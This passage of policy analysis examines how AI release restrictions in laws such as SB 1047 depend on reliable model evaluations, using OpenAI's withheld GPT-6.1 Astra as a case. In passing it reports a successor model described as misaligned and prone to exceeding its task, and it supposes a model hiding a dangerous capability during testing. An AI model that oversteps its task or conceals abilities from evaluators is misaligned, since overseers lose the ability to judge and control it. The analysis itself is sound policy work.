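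The decision also probably hurt OpenAI less than many legal refusals would. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to its range the week before and said more were coming soon. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The episode does not show that a company would hold back a model if it had no replacement and a competitor was about to take its customers.

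The quick replacement also does not show that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still found GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and prone to going beyond its task. That is one commentator's opinion, and it does not show how the model performed on the two evaluations its predecessor failed.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra might not have triggered the release prohibitions in SB 1047 or New York's original act. Those clauses concerned mass casualties and very large damage, and public accounts of the decision describe neither. OpenAI's private standard was stricter than the law would have been, at least on honesty and obedience.

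A legal rule could also change how companies test. A company that runs tests for its own use wants to find problems before customers do. If a bad result made release unlawful, the company would have a reason to choose easier tests or stop testing once it had a good result. The rule would therefore need outside evaluators, or at least minimum requirements for the tests.

### Which clauses depend most on good tests

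Of these conditions, a developer determination depends most on good tests. The original SB 1047 required a developer making this determination to "reasonably exclude" a dangerous capability, and current tests are worst at showing that a capability is absent. A licence has the same weakness if officials must find the model itself safe, but it depends less on tests if officials mainly examine the company's security and safeguards, as the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework seemed to intend.

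Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also require a reliable way to compare a model with humans across most fields. A test that produces three very different results for software tasks alone would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

A risk prohibition can work with weaker tests, because a court can consider the results alongside the company's safeguards, its internal warnings and what happened with similar models. Poor tests still make the attorney general's case harder, because the state has the burden of proof.

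A power to stop deployment requires evidence of danger, which tests can provide more reliably than evidence of safety. If an evaluator watches a model break into a realistic copy of an electric utility's network, the secretary of commerce has specific evidence to act on. But a model that hides this ability during testing would stay on the market until someone discovered the ability in use.

Requirements to evaluate models or publish information depend least on good tests, because a developer can comply whatever the results are. Bad tests would make the reports less useful and might falsely reassure customers, but developers could still obey the law and release harmless models. These requirements could also help improve the tests, if evaluators can compare their predictions with what models do after release.
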